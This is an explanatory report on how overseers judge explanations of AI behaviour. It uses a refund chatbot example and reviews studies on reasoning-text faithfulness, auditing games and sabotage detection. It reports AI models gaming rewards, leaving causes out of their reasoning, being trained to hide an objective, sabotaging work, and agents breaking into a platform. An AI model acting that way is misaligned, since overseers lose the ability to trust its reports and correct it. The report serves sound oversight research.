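Beliefs also affect which evidence people look for. Kliegr and colleagues describe a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to discover the rule behind them. They propose other sequences, and the experimenter tells them whether each one fits. Someone who suspects that the numbers go up by two might try 3, 5, 7 and learn that it fits. Every other sequence that goes up by two will fit too, because the actual rule is only that the numbers increase. People can discover that this guess is too narrow only by trying a sequence that breaks it, such as 1, 2, 9.

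An overseer who tests A by sending the chatbot late requests from angry customers is in the same position. If the chatbot grants them, the result fits A and the rival explanation (B and C) equally well, so the overseer has to send calm requests too.

Reading only the refunds that the chatbot has already granted causes a similar problem. Suppose the shop received 200 late requests:

| | Refund granted | Refund refused | Share granted |
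|---|---|---|---|
| Angry customers | 96 | 64 | 60% |
| Calm customers | 24 | 16 | 60% |

Angry customers received 96 of the 120 refunds, so an overseer who reads only those transcripts will find A convincing. Yet the chatbot was no more likely to refund angry customers than calm ones. Kliegr and colleagues list a related error, confusion of the inverse. Here the overseer would take the fact that 80 per cent of refunds went to angry customers to mean that 80 per cent of angry customers got refunds.

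Looking for confirming cases is often a good strategy, as Kliegr and colleagues acknowledge, because it can expose a guess that is too broad. If the chatbot gives in only to angry customers who threaten to post a bad review, it will refuse some of the overseer's angry requests, showing that A is too broad. But if the chatbot grants all late requests, angry or calm, testing angry requests will never reveal that A is too narrow. Overseers don't know beforehand which way their guess is wrong, so they need to test calm requests as well as angry ones.

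### Predictions that nobody has checked

Sometimes an overseer has to choose between only two explanations, A and B, before all the tests are in. If the chatbot placates angry customers (A), it would probably give them discount codes too, but misreading dates (B) would not lead it to do so. If the shop keeps no record of discount codes, they belong to A's latent scope, the effects that an explanation predicts but nobody has been able to check.

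An unchecked prediction should not count for or against an explanation. Say the probability that the chatbot has handed out codes is 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if B is true. Finding codes would favour A by 9 to 1, and finding none would favour B by 9 to 1. While nobody knows, both outcomes remain possible under each explanation, and the likelihood ratio is:

(0.9 + 0.1) / (0.1 + 0.9) = 1

*Harry Potter and the sorcerer's scope* (Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer, 2010) found that people nevertheless prefer the explanation with fewer unchecked effects. In one of its puzzles, a spell has left Neville with lumps and spots, and nobody knows whether he also has bumps. People think Hermione is more likely to have cast a spell that causes only lumps and spots than one that causes all three. Participants rated such explanations as more satisfying and more likely, and also preferred them in an experiment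 that varied the information about base rates. This latent scope bias would work against A in the discount-code case.

Johnson (2017), in *Cognition as Sense-Making*, suggests that people guess what the missing evidence would show. Most of the effects in these puzzles are rare, so people assume that the unseen effect is absent and count that against the explanation that predicted it. If so, their preference should reverse when the unseen effect is common.

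Johnson tested this on 33 people with puzzles such as one about faulty robots. One fault always turned on a signal called DUF. Another, equally common, always turned on both DUF and a second signal, XGR. One robot had DUF on, but nobody knew whether its XGR was on. Johnson varied how many robots in general had XGR on. This should have made no difference to people's judgements, because the two faults were equally common and each fully explained the one known signal. On a scale from −5 to 5, a negative average means that people favoured the explanation with no unchecked effect.

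| Robots with the unchecked signal on | Average preference |
|---|---|
| 5% | −1.95 |
| 35% | −1.25 |
| 65% | 0.86 |
| 95% | 2.80 |

The preference reversed, as Johnson had predicted. Each person saw all four percentages in different puzzles and may have guessed that the numbers were supposed to matter. But when another 34 people learned how common the known signal was, their averages stayed between −0.50 and −1.18, so this guessing probably explains only a small part of the effect.

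The bias may have other causes. An experimenter who says that nobody knows whether Neville has bumps may seem to be hinting that he has none, since bumps would be hard to miss. Or people may compare the known symptoms with each spell's list of effects and choose the closer match. Matching always favours the shorter list, so it can't explain the reversal. Hints probably don't explain it either, because the puzzles described the missing signal in the same way whatever the percentage. Either could still have contributed to the original results.

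Stephan (2023), in *Revisiting the narrow latent scope bias in explanatory reasoning*, argues that the bias appears only under narrow conditions and with certain tasks, such as those that force people to choose one explanation. Johnson's experiment was also small, so overseers may not generally avoid explanations with unchecked predictions. The experiment is better evidence that people treat guesses about missing evidence as observations, which can make an explanation seem either more or less likely. An overseer who knows that most shop chatbots hand out discount codes might assume that this one does too, and count that as evidence for A, though nobody has checked.

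Johnson also reports that people count a failed prediction heavily against an explanation but give it little credit for a successful one. If overseers do the same, one failure will outweigh several successes for an explanation that makes many specific predictions, even though that kind of explanation gives an auditor the most to test. A vague explanation will avoid the penalty because it makes no specific predictions that could fail.

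### Explaining a machine by its purpose

According to explanation A, the chatbot grants refunds to calm angry customers. Explanation B describes a malfunction and gives the chatbot no purpose. People usually explain each other's actions by goals, and they often explain machines the same way. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies that tested whether people prefer explanations that cite a goal.

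In the first study, 54 people watched short animations of traffic seen from above and explained what a blue car did. In one animation, the car slows down at a corner where a building blocks its view, turns right and stops for pedestrians. The researchers told half of the participants that the car was driving itself. Everyone answered four questions about each animation: what the car did, why it did this rather than something else to reach its goal, how its surroundings influenced it, and what changes would have made it act differently. Many people mentioned purposes even when asked only what the car did. Of the 361 answers to that question, 138 contained phrases such as "in order to" or "to let".

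Another 382 people then rated the 986 answers to the last three questions. They judged how much each explanation referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions, how many causes it mentioned, and whether it was satisfying, complete and detailed enough. They also judged whether it helped them decide when to trust the car. References to goals best predicted the ratings of both quality and trust. The number of causes also predicted them, which fits the preference for complexity that people show when they rate finished explanations.

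What the writers were asked to explain mattered less than what the raters saw in their explanations. Explanations about the car's goals and about its surroundings did almost equally well, and both did only slightly better than explanations about what would have changed its behaviour. Nearly three quarters of the explanations mixed at least two of these approaches. The same people judged both purpose and quality, so a rater who liked an explanation may have scored it generously on everything.

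The low ratings for the last kind of answer could be a concern, because an overseer who runs a counterfactual test is asking that same question, but they may partly reflect the instructions given to the writers. The researchers had told them that the car's new actions need not be sensible, and some answers hardly explained what the car had done. One said only that the car could have kept going and perhaps hit the pedestrians. Gyevnar and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people preferred explanations of this form for simpler systems, such as a program that decides whether a driver has drunk too much.

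Ratings did not depend on whether the writer thought the car was driving itself. This suggests that people attribute purposes to a self-driving car as readily as to a human driver. The comparison is limited, though, because the second study's questions referred to the car as self-driving in both cases.

No AI was driving the cars in the animations, and nobody scored the explanations for correctness. For the refund chatbot, the studies therefore suggest only that overseers will find A more appealing than B, whatever the evidence. They don't suggest that explanations by purpose are usually wrong. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that such explanations are useful because purposes stay the same when circumstances change. For example, a driver who wants to get home will take another route if the usual road is closed.

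An overseer can test this by removing the chatbot's ability to grant refunds. If A is true, the chatbot should start offering angry customers something else, such as a voucher or free delivery. If it only misreads dates, it should treat angry and calm customers alike. If the reward for short conversations (C) is the cause, it should also turn to another quick way of ending conversations, but with calm customers as much as angry ones.

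### Detail and the feeling of understanding

People tend to overestimate how deeply they understand the way things work, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In the usual demonstration, people rate their understanding of a familiar device such as a zip, try to write down how it works step by step, and then lower their rating. People can have a similar illusion about an AI. Many of Baer and colleagues' participants said they understood a simulated AI that they could barely predict.

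Even an empty explanation can encourage this feeling. Suppose the chatbot writes, "I approved this refund because the request qualified for approval." This has the form of a reason, but it fits A, B and C equally well. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, note that such "placebic" explanations can persuade people by seeming informative. The evidence is mixed, because the ratings in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* did not reliably differ even between useful explanations and no explanation.

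Correll and colleagues tested explanations full of accurate but unhelpful information, which are harder to detect. "Trust junk" is an existing term for parts of an explanation that raise trust without any meaningful connection to how the model works. The researchers built a model from the records of about 20,000 people who took the American bar exam, which law graduates must pass to practise. It predicts that Black men will fail and everyone else will pass, and it uses no other information. The model is right 93.7 per cent of the time, but predicting a pass for everyone would be right 94.8 per cent of the time, because most candidates pass.

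The 83 participants, recruited online, saw eight candidates with the model's predictions and judged whether each one would pass. They were in three groups:

- The first group (28 people) saw the candidate's profile, the prediction, and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model.
- The second group (27 people) also saw statistics about the model's accuracy.
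- The third group (28 people) saw all of this, plus charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of three similar candidates.

All the information was true, but the researchers chose it to mislead. The charts covered every kind of information in the records, as if the model used all of it. The profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which hid that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

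People in the third group agreed with the model on 82.6 per cent of the candidates, compared with 69.5 per cent in the other two groups. Of their mistakes, 89.3 per cent came from following the model, compared with 75.3 per cent in the other groups. They were also more satisfied with the explanation than both other groups, and they trusted the model more than the first group did (25.3 against 16.8 on the trust scale).

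The results on fairness were weaker. On a seven-point scale, the first group rated the model 3.9 for racial fairness, while both other groups rated it 4.8, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between the groups. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people in the first group mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either other group.

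Nobody fully identified the rule. Three people, one in each group, got part of it, for example by naming race together with family income. A law student called the model unfair because admissions test scores, grades and class rankings imperfectly predict who will pass, but the model used none of these. True information about a candidate had made a false explanation of the model look natural, and even a critical reader accepted it.

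The sample was small, and trained auditors might do better than the lay people who took part. The third group received two additions at once, and either could have caused the difference. The real results of similar candidates were evidence about who would pass, so some of the extra agreement may have been reasonable. No group saw an equally long explanation that included something useful, such as how much the model relied on race, so the study can't separate the effect of irrelevant detail from the effect of detail in general.

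People do not always favour longer explanations, either. In the driving studies, people rated longer explanations higher, as in the work on complexity preferences. But Pafla's participants trusted short extracts from the text more than ChatGPT's explanations, which tended to be longer. Pafla and colleagues can only speculate about why. One possibility is that a short extract lets people check an answer at a glance, whereas the profiles and charts in the bar exam study gave them plenty to read but no way to check what the model was doing.

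Language models that judge explanations have similar weaknesses. *Quality Without Usefulness* suggests that explanations can make them overconfident. Extra detail can also make them too suspicious, as in the restaurant audits by Chen and colleagues. An overseer who asks an AI for a second opinion on explanation A may therefore add a different bias instead of removing one.

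## Can people tell from a model's written reasoning what caused its output?

An overseer of the refund chatbot could read only its reasoning text and ignore other kinds of explanation. This could mislead the overseer if the text leaves out the real cause of an output, or if it includes the cause but the overseer credits the wrong sentence. Most research on omissions checks models' texts automatically, without human readers, while the main evidence on misreading comes from an experiment with 80 people. All of the studies below concern AI systems, so they need less extrapolation than the puzzles about alien diseases.

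### When the text leaves out the cause

Researchers usually test whether written reasoning omits a cause by adding a known influence to the prompt. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice exam questions and checked whether the reasoning text mentioned the hints that had influenced the answer. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Texts that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so reasoning that looks thorough may still leave out the cause. When further training made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

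Young repeated the experiment on 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints. For any given question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model itself in an earlier conversation, and a third to an answer key accessed without authorisation. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as the cause. Another language model then judged whether the written reasoning relied on the hint.

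The text acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of 10,276 such cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. The rate also depended on the hint. It was 79 per cent for the answer key, 54 per cent for the professor and 36 per cent for the earlier conversation.

Some written reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may not be omitting a cause. Adding any text to a question can change a model's answer, and a random switch away from the right answer would land on the hinted one a third of the time. In those cases the model did not choose the answer because the hint suggested it, so its reasoning is not incomplete for leaving the hint out.

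Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports a much lower figure from a study of 9,154 trials with 11 models. The main experiment used two hints. One was a tag that marked a wrong answer as verified, and the other was a remark that a usually correct user believed the wrong answer. When Mehta told the models only to think step by step, they mentioned the hint in 20.7 per cent of 1,908 trials. But this figure includes trials in which the model ignored the hint. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly explained what GDP stands for and did not mention a tag that pointed to another answer. The tag had not changed the answer, so leaving it out did not make the explanation incorrect.

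All three studies tested DeepSeek-R1, with very different results:

| Study | Cases counted | DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Benton and colleagues | Hint influenced the answer | 39% |
| Young | Answer switched to the hinted one | 74.8% |
| Mehta | All trials with a hint | 32.3% |

Young suggests that his figure is higher because his hints were more explicit, his judge was more lenient, and DeepSeek-R1 may have changed since. Mehta searched for keywords, including common ones such as "notice" and "believes", and nobody checked the results by hand. Omissions are common, but no single rate applies to a new model.

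### What an overseer can learn from silence

Suppose the refund chatbot's reasoning text never mentions that a customer was angry. If the chatbot does placate angry customers (A), its text might still leave this out. Young's professor hint is perhaps the closest parallel, since it also invites the model to give in to somebody, and models failed to acknowledge it 46 per cent of the time. If the rival explanation (B and C) is true, the text should not give anger as a reason at all. With prior odds of 3 to 1 for A, one silent text gives:

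3 × 0.46/1 ≈ 1.4, or odds of 1.4 to 1

When the text doesn't mention anger, the probability of A falls from 75 to about 58 per cent, so the omission is weak evidence against A. More texts that omit anger may add little, because a chatbot that leaves it out once may leave it out every time.

An overseer who sees only the chatbot's final answers learns even less. Young searched for keywords about the hints and found them in about 88 per cent of reasoning texts but only 29 per cent of final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. Young describes this as suppression, although there is little reason for an answer to an exam question to discuss where a hint came from.

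Asking models directly whether they noticed a hint doesn't solve the problem. In Mehta's study, models that had just answered a question said in 99.4 per cent of cases that they had noticed one. Mehta concludes that they deliberately leave hints out, but acknowledges that the question may have prompted them to say yes. This is a serious worry because in another of Mehta's experiments, models told to report any hints before answering reported one in 68 per cent of questions that contained none. When questions did contain hints, models reported them about 88 per cent of the time in the experiment that used the widest range of hints. A reported hint therefore raises the odds that the question contained one by a factor of only about 1.3 (0.88/0.68).

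Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences into the reasoning texts of three models. The insertions reliably changed the outputs, but the models gave unrelated explanations instead of acknowledging them. This shows that a reasoning text can help cause an output and still be an unreliable way to find out what caused it.

Models' explanations also leave out ordinary causes, not just artificially planted hints. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removed single objects from photographs and asked eight models questions about the images. The explanations sometimes omitted objects whose removal greatly changed the models' answer probabilities, and mentioned objects whose removal had little effect.

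In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well the reasoning text of its new model GPT-6 Astra can be monitored, according to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) expect the decline to continue as models become more capable, partly because better models can solve more problems without writing out any reasoning. They call this ability an imperfect measure of how hard a model is to monitor.

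### Which sentence mattered?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence in a reasoning text a later one depends on. They had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 school arithmetic problems, which produced 30 texts. They then found the correct answers with a counterfactual test:

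1. Choose a target sentence in the text.
2. Delete one earlier sentence and keep everything else up to the target.
3. Have the model write the next sentence again, always choosing the most probable continuation so that chance can't affect the result.
4. Have another language model rate the similarity between the new sentence and the target. A rating of 2 or less out of 10 means that the target depended on the deleted sentence, and 8 or more means that it did not.

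The researchers checked 200 of these ratings by hand and agreed with all of them. They did this for every earlier sentence except the one directly before the target, because the model would write that one again if it were missing.

Each question showed the arithmetic problem, the text up to the target, and four marked sentences. The target depended on exactly one of these. Participants also saw how the model's new sentence began when the correct option was missing. All 80 participants were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and the best scorers earned a bonus. They each answered 50 questions, typically spending 44 seconds on each.

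Participants answered correctly 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The best participant scored 48 per cent and the worst scored 12. A background in science or technology, frequent use of AI and more time spent on a question made no clear difference.

On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same option. According to the body of the paper, that option was correct on 40 per cent of these questions, or 10 of them. The abstract gives 42 per cent, which can't be right because it would mean 10.5 questions. Someone guessing would get 10 or more of the 25 right about 7 per cent of the time, so even the most popular answers were not clearly more accurate than guesses. But participants agreed too often for their errors to be random, which suggests they shared an idea of how the text worked.

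The average also hides a large difference between the models. Participants did better than guessing on DeepSeek-R1's texts, scoring 37.8 per cent, but worse than guessing on Qwen3's, scoring 20.9 per cent, because their intuitions led them away from the correct answer. There were only about 25 questions for each model, so a few odd ones could account for much of this gap.

### The sprint question

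Levy and colleagues illustrate the task with a problem about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model has to calculate how many metres he runs. The target sentence in its reasoning text is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four options are:

| Option | Earlier sentence |
|---|---|
| A | An opening remark that James is doing sprints |
| B | A summary of the problem, including the 60 metres |
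| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." |
| D | "First, let's understand the components here." |

The correct answer is C, though B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the number that the target repeats. Without C, the model writes a sentence that begins "So first, maybe I should find". Perhaps the phrase "step by step" leads the model to restate the facts one at a time, and without it the model moves straight to planning the calculation. Deleting B does not have this effect, presumably because the problem still states the length of a sprint.

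In this example, a sentence that a reader would dismiss as filler surprisingly changed what the model wrote next. The result is hard to interpret, though, because the sentence may have changed only the order in which the model mentioned things, and the model could still have used the 60 metres in the same way.

### How much follows from the 29 per cent?

The low similarity ratings show that the changes went beyond rephrasing, but they don't show whether the reasoning changed or only the order or emphasis. Some questions clearly involve reasoning. In a problem about a dance class, the model works out that 16 students remain and then starts calculating 25 per cent of 16. The second sentence depends on the first, and most participants saw this. In a problem about buying glasses, the model finishes its calculation and writes "Wait, is that right?" This depended on the text's opening phrase, "Okay,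 let's see", without which the model went straight to its conclusion. Dropping a check is a real change, but it is hard to see how any reader could have traced it to the opening phrase.

Redundant causes, like the match and the lightning in the forest fire, are a bigger problem. In a problem about sheep, the target sentence multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by four to get the number in Charleston. Most participants thought the target depended on an early sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. The test marked them wrong because the model repeats that fact directly before the target, so deleting the early sentence still leaves the fact available. The participants had probably identified information that the model used, though perhaps not the copy it used.

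Levy and colleagues argue that their test understates how badly people misread these texts, because finding one dependency is easier than finding them all. That would follow if every option marked wrong had no influence, but some may have had influence that deletion didn't reveal because the same information appeared elsewhere. Changing a sentence instead of deleting it would help to settle this. If option B said that each sprint was 70 metres, the next few sentences would show whether the model took the length from its own text or from the problem. According to Young, Lanham and colleagues (2023) similarly inserted mistakes into reasoning texts and found that how much the answer depended on the text varied greatly between tasks.

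Always choosing the most probable continuation also obscures how much each sentence matters. If deleting a sentence lowers the probability of the model's original continuation from 51 to 49 per cent, and another continuation overtakes it, the test records a dependency. If deleting a different sentence lowers the probability from 99 to 60 per cent, the test records none, although that sentence mattered much more. Regenerating the target many times with some randomness would measure the size of each effect.

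Each question also had exactly one right option, so the experiment can't show whether readers tend to see too few causes or too many. Participants could not choose the sentence directly before the target, which will often be the most natural candidate. The 29 per cent figure therefore doesn't estimate how often people understand a reasoning text in ordinary use.

Levy and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, including the single dependency per question and the use of only two models. They chose easy arithmetic so that participants could concentrate on the dependencies, and they expect similar results in other subjects. That is plausible but untested, and harder problems may give different results. If a model can solve a problem almost immediately, it can do so with little reliance on its text, whereas on a hard problem it may have to write out intermediate results that a reader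 can follow. The 50 questions come from only 15 problems, and there seems to be no independent replication yet.

The experiment is good evidence that people can't predict the effect of deleting one sentence, but weaker evidence that they can't find the cause of a decision. Still, it should worry anyone who relies on careful reading to decide whether a text is correct. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), for instance, human annotators read a reasoning text and label it as faithful or unfaithful to the model's internal process. If people misjudge which sentences matter, these labels may partly measure how plausible the text seems.

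### Text as working memory

The later paper *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why reading a model's written reasoning might not reveal what caused its output. It compares the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. The person will write whatever helps them continue. They may do several calculations in their head and record only the result, or use a private code that an onlooker would misread.

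Their mathematical example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number after the first can be calculated from the earlier ones:

42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1

A program that works this way needs the earlier numbers, but readers can't tell from the list what formula it used. They can't even tell whether it used the list, since another program could calculate the sixth number directly as 252/6 and print the same sequence. A third could add 10 to every number it stores and subtract 10 at the end. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and a reader might conclude that the program had made a mistake.

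This argument shows that a readable text could differ from the process behind it, but not how often it does. Levy and colleagues themselves suggest that training on ordinary language may lead models to use words in roughly their usual sense. They also state as a general fact that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation, but Young's results suggest that faithfulness is a matter of degree. When hints changed its answers, one model acknowledged them about 90 per cent of the time.

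### Reading the reasoning of agents at work

AI agents carry out long tasks through actions such as running programs and searching for information, and they may write reasoning text as they work. Investigators already rely on this text. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research organisation Redwood Research, led an inquiry into the attack. He said the inquiry would have been much harder without reasoning transcripts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026).

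This is an experienced investigator's opinion rather than a test against a known cause, but it is compatible with the experiments. Investigators may only need to find a passage where an agent writes down a plan to break in. According to Young, Baker and colleagues argue that reasoning text can be useful for this kind of monitoring even if it is an incomplete account of the model's process. Working out why the agent formed the plan is harder, and more like the task that Levy's participants found so difficult.

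Some overseers may read a second model's account of an agent's actions instead of the agent's own text. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026), three language models explained the actions of an agent that adjusted electricity generation to meet demand. For ten steps, the researchers fed the agent demand readings that were 600 megawatts too high. The 30 explanations from that period accurately described what the agent believed, but none suggested that the belief might be based on false data.

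The error was only slightly larger than the agent's usual error of about 400 megawatts, so a simple alarm might have missed it too. The instructions also told the models to focus on practical implications instead of the mathematics. The study shows that such accounts can miss a cause, but it had no human readers, so it doesn't show how often the accounts would mislead overseers.

Most experiments with human readers have not tested whether people can tell what caused a model's output. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people accepted more of a model's answers as correct when they saw its reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted omissions, contradictions and invented details in reasoning about social situations and asked people to find them. Both tasks matter to overseers, but people can spot a bad argument without knowing whether it caused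 the output, and even a sound argument may not have influenced it.

None of these experiments shows whether overseers of a working agent find the true cause more often with its reasoning text than with a record of its actions alone. An agent's text may run to thousands of lines, so the overseer has to choose what to read and may stop at the first passage that fits an existing suspicion. The overseer can also check what the agent wrote against what it did. Levy's participants, who were members of the public, could not do this, and experienced investigators might make good use of it.

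Faults with several causes are another gap. If misread dates (B) and the reward for short conversations (C) both cause the refunds, the chatbot's reasoning text may well contain the misread date, because it has to compare dates to apply the policy. But the text, like a list of highlighted words, may show no trace of the reward. An overseer who understands every sentence could then report only B. An experiment would have to plant both causes to find out how often this happens.

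## How do these preferences affect audits of AI systems?

An auditor who discovers that the refund chatbot misreads dates (B) has found a true cause and may stop looking, even if the reward for short conversations (C) also causes refunds. A preference for simple explanations would make stopping more tempting, while a preference for complex ones would tempt the auditor to keep adding causes. But no published experiment seems to have varied the number of causes in explanations of an AI system and scored auditors' choices, so the link between these preferences and audit errors is an inference from psychology.

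In the nearest recent experiment, *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), 73 people compared solutions to problems about finding the best combination of items. They preferred solutions that were simpler on three measures of complexity. The experiment recorded only their preferences, so it can't show whether liking simplicity leads anyone to a wrong explanation.

### How a simplicity preference could mislead an audit

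Suppose both causes are present and the chatbot grants 58 per cent of late requests, as in the earlier example. When the auditor makes the dates unmistakable, the share falls to 30 per cent, the rate that C produces alone. The drop shows that B is a cause, but an auditor who expects a single cause may stop there and attribute the remaining refunds to ordinary mistakes.

An auditor can be right to stop looking for C. Suppose a search costs £1,000 and is sure to find C if it exists, while leaving C in place would cost the shop £4,000 in refunds. The search is worthwhile if the probability of C is above 25 per cent (1,000/4,000). Four in ten similar chatbots had such a reward. Before the auditor considers the refund rate, the probability of C is therefore 40 per cent, so the auditor should keep looking.

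A strong simplicity preference would reverse that decision. The odds against C are 3 to 2. If the auditor gives the one-cause explanation the fourfold advantage that Lombrozo estimated in her study of alien diseases, the odds become 6 to 1, and C seems only 14 per cent likely. However, the students in that study were choosing between rival explanations, and nobody knows whether people give the same advantage to "B" over "B and C".

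Once auditors have settled on B, they may also remember the evidence as more favourable to it than it was, as Lombrozo's students did with the disease they had chosen. They could recount the misread dates from the transcripts, but they have little reason to if they already feel sure of the answer.

The last step is the repair. If the shop fixes only the dates, refunds to late customers fall by almost half, which looks like success. The manager closes the case, and the developers may use the same reward to train the next chatbot. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, says investigators of AI incidents should ask whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

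### How a complexity preference could mislead an audit

People who rate finished explanations often prefer those that name more causes. Auditors write for such readers, so they may list more causes even if they don't share this preference. A report on the refund chatbot might name B and C and add that the chatbot is slightly more generous at night, with long messages and with customers who write in capitals. All of this could be true, but the manager would have five things to fix and wouldn't know that B and C cause nearly all the refunds.

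Minor causes are also expensive to check. To compare the refund rate with a supposed cause (p) and without it (q), the number of conversations needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The constant 7.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For B, which raises the rate from 30 to 58 per cent, n is about 45. For a minor cause that raises it from 58 to 60 per cent, n is about 9,500, or 19,000 conversations across the two groups. Hardly anyone will run that many to test one line of a report, so a minor cause will probably stay in the report even if it is false.

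A long list of causes is also hard to refute as a whole. If the shop removes one cause and the refunds continue, the auditor can say that the other causes are responsible. This is sometimes true, for example when B and C are each enough to produce a refund. But the shop can't find out that a report is wrong if the report fits every possible result.

Researchers have tested parts of these two arguments, mostly outside AI:

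| Supposed step in an audit | Closest evidence | Tested on AI explanations? |
|---|---|---|
| The search stops at the first sufficient cause | People chose one alien disease over a more probable pair | No |
| Memory favours the chosen cause | People overestimated how common their chosen disease was | No |
| The repair covers only that cause | None | No |
| Reports fill with minor causes | People rated fuller explanations higher | Yes, but only their ratings |
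| Readers fail to challenge a long report | Accurate but irrelevant details made people agree more with a biased exam model | Yes, but with details instead of causes |

### One hidden aim behind 52 habits

Blind auditing games test whole investigations. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers planted a single cause for a model's many strange behaviours.

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI that scores answers in place of a human judge. The researchers invented 52 errors that a reward model might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that includes chocolate, even one for an omelette. They used fake documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these errors, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The planted objective was to get high scores from reward models, whether or not the answers were good.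 They also trained the model never to admit that it had this objective.

The other five errors, which were outside the model's training, served as a check. The model exploited them too. This is good evidence for a general aim, because a model that had only learned 47 separate habits would have had no reason to do so. The researchers rewarded each of the 47 trained habits directly, so those habits have an additional cause, but only the general aim accounts for all 52.

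Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Only three could examine a sample of the training data. After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain the behaviour's root cause and list everything else the model did "for the same reason". The organisers graded the teams on whether they said that the model had learned to exploit systematic errors in reward models, and whether they listed all 52 behaviours.

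The three teams with training data succeeded, and the team without it failed. The successful teams found the small part of the data that described the errors. They could then read the full list or question the model about reward models.

The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes. The researcher's team used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. An ordinary search of the training data by meaning later found the documents equally well. But a search with a chocolate omelette recipe returned only other recipes, while the features active as the model wrote that recipe included some about reward-model errors. The researchers ran a counterfactual test of the common cause inside the model by switching those features on and off, and found that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

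A preference for simple explanations would have helped in this game. A team would have failed if it had blamed the chocolate on too many dessert recipes and then found a separate cause for each of the other habits. However, the game can't show whether the teams had this preference, because the organisers hinted at a single cause by asking what else the model did "for the same reason".

Anthropic also warns against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. Three of the four teams succeeded, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 19 to 99 per cent for the success rate. If one team was going to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a one in four chance it would be the team without data. Real training data is also unlikely to include documents that neatly describe the fault.

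In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. They found one internal feature that was active when the model quoted country populations, used needless decimal places, recommended films or encouraged users to vote. This is consistent with the habits sharing a cause, but the feature could accompany them without producing them. In the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects.

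The replication also suggests that a technique that works on one planted flaw may fail on a very similar one. The original model revealed information about reward-model errors in 1.2 per cent of samples when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4 per cent when it completed a description of an AI assistant. Both techniques almost always failed on the new model after Sheshadri and colleagues trained it to resist questioning.

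### Three saboteurs and two harmless models

Auditors who expect a single hidden cause may see one where none exists. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and two had not. The saboteurs were "overt" because nobody had trained them to evade an audit.

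An AI auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of the models' behaviour in test situations. Samuel Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for the saboteurs and below 50 per cent for the harmless models. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3 per cent of the time.

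| | 2025 game | 2026 game |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers planted | One aim behind 52 habits | Sabotage in three of five models |
| Trained to hide it? | Yes | No |
| Auditors | Four teams | One researcher with an auditing agent |
| Question | Why does the model do this, and what else does it do for the same reason? | Which models are saboteurs? |
| Result | Three teams succeeded | All five identified correctly |

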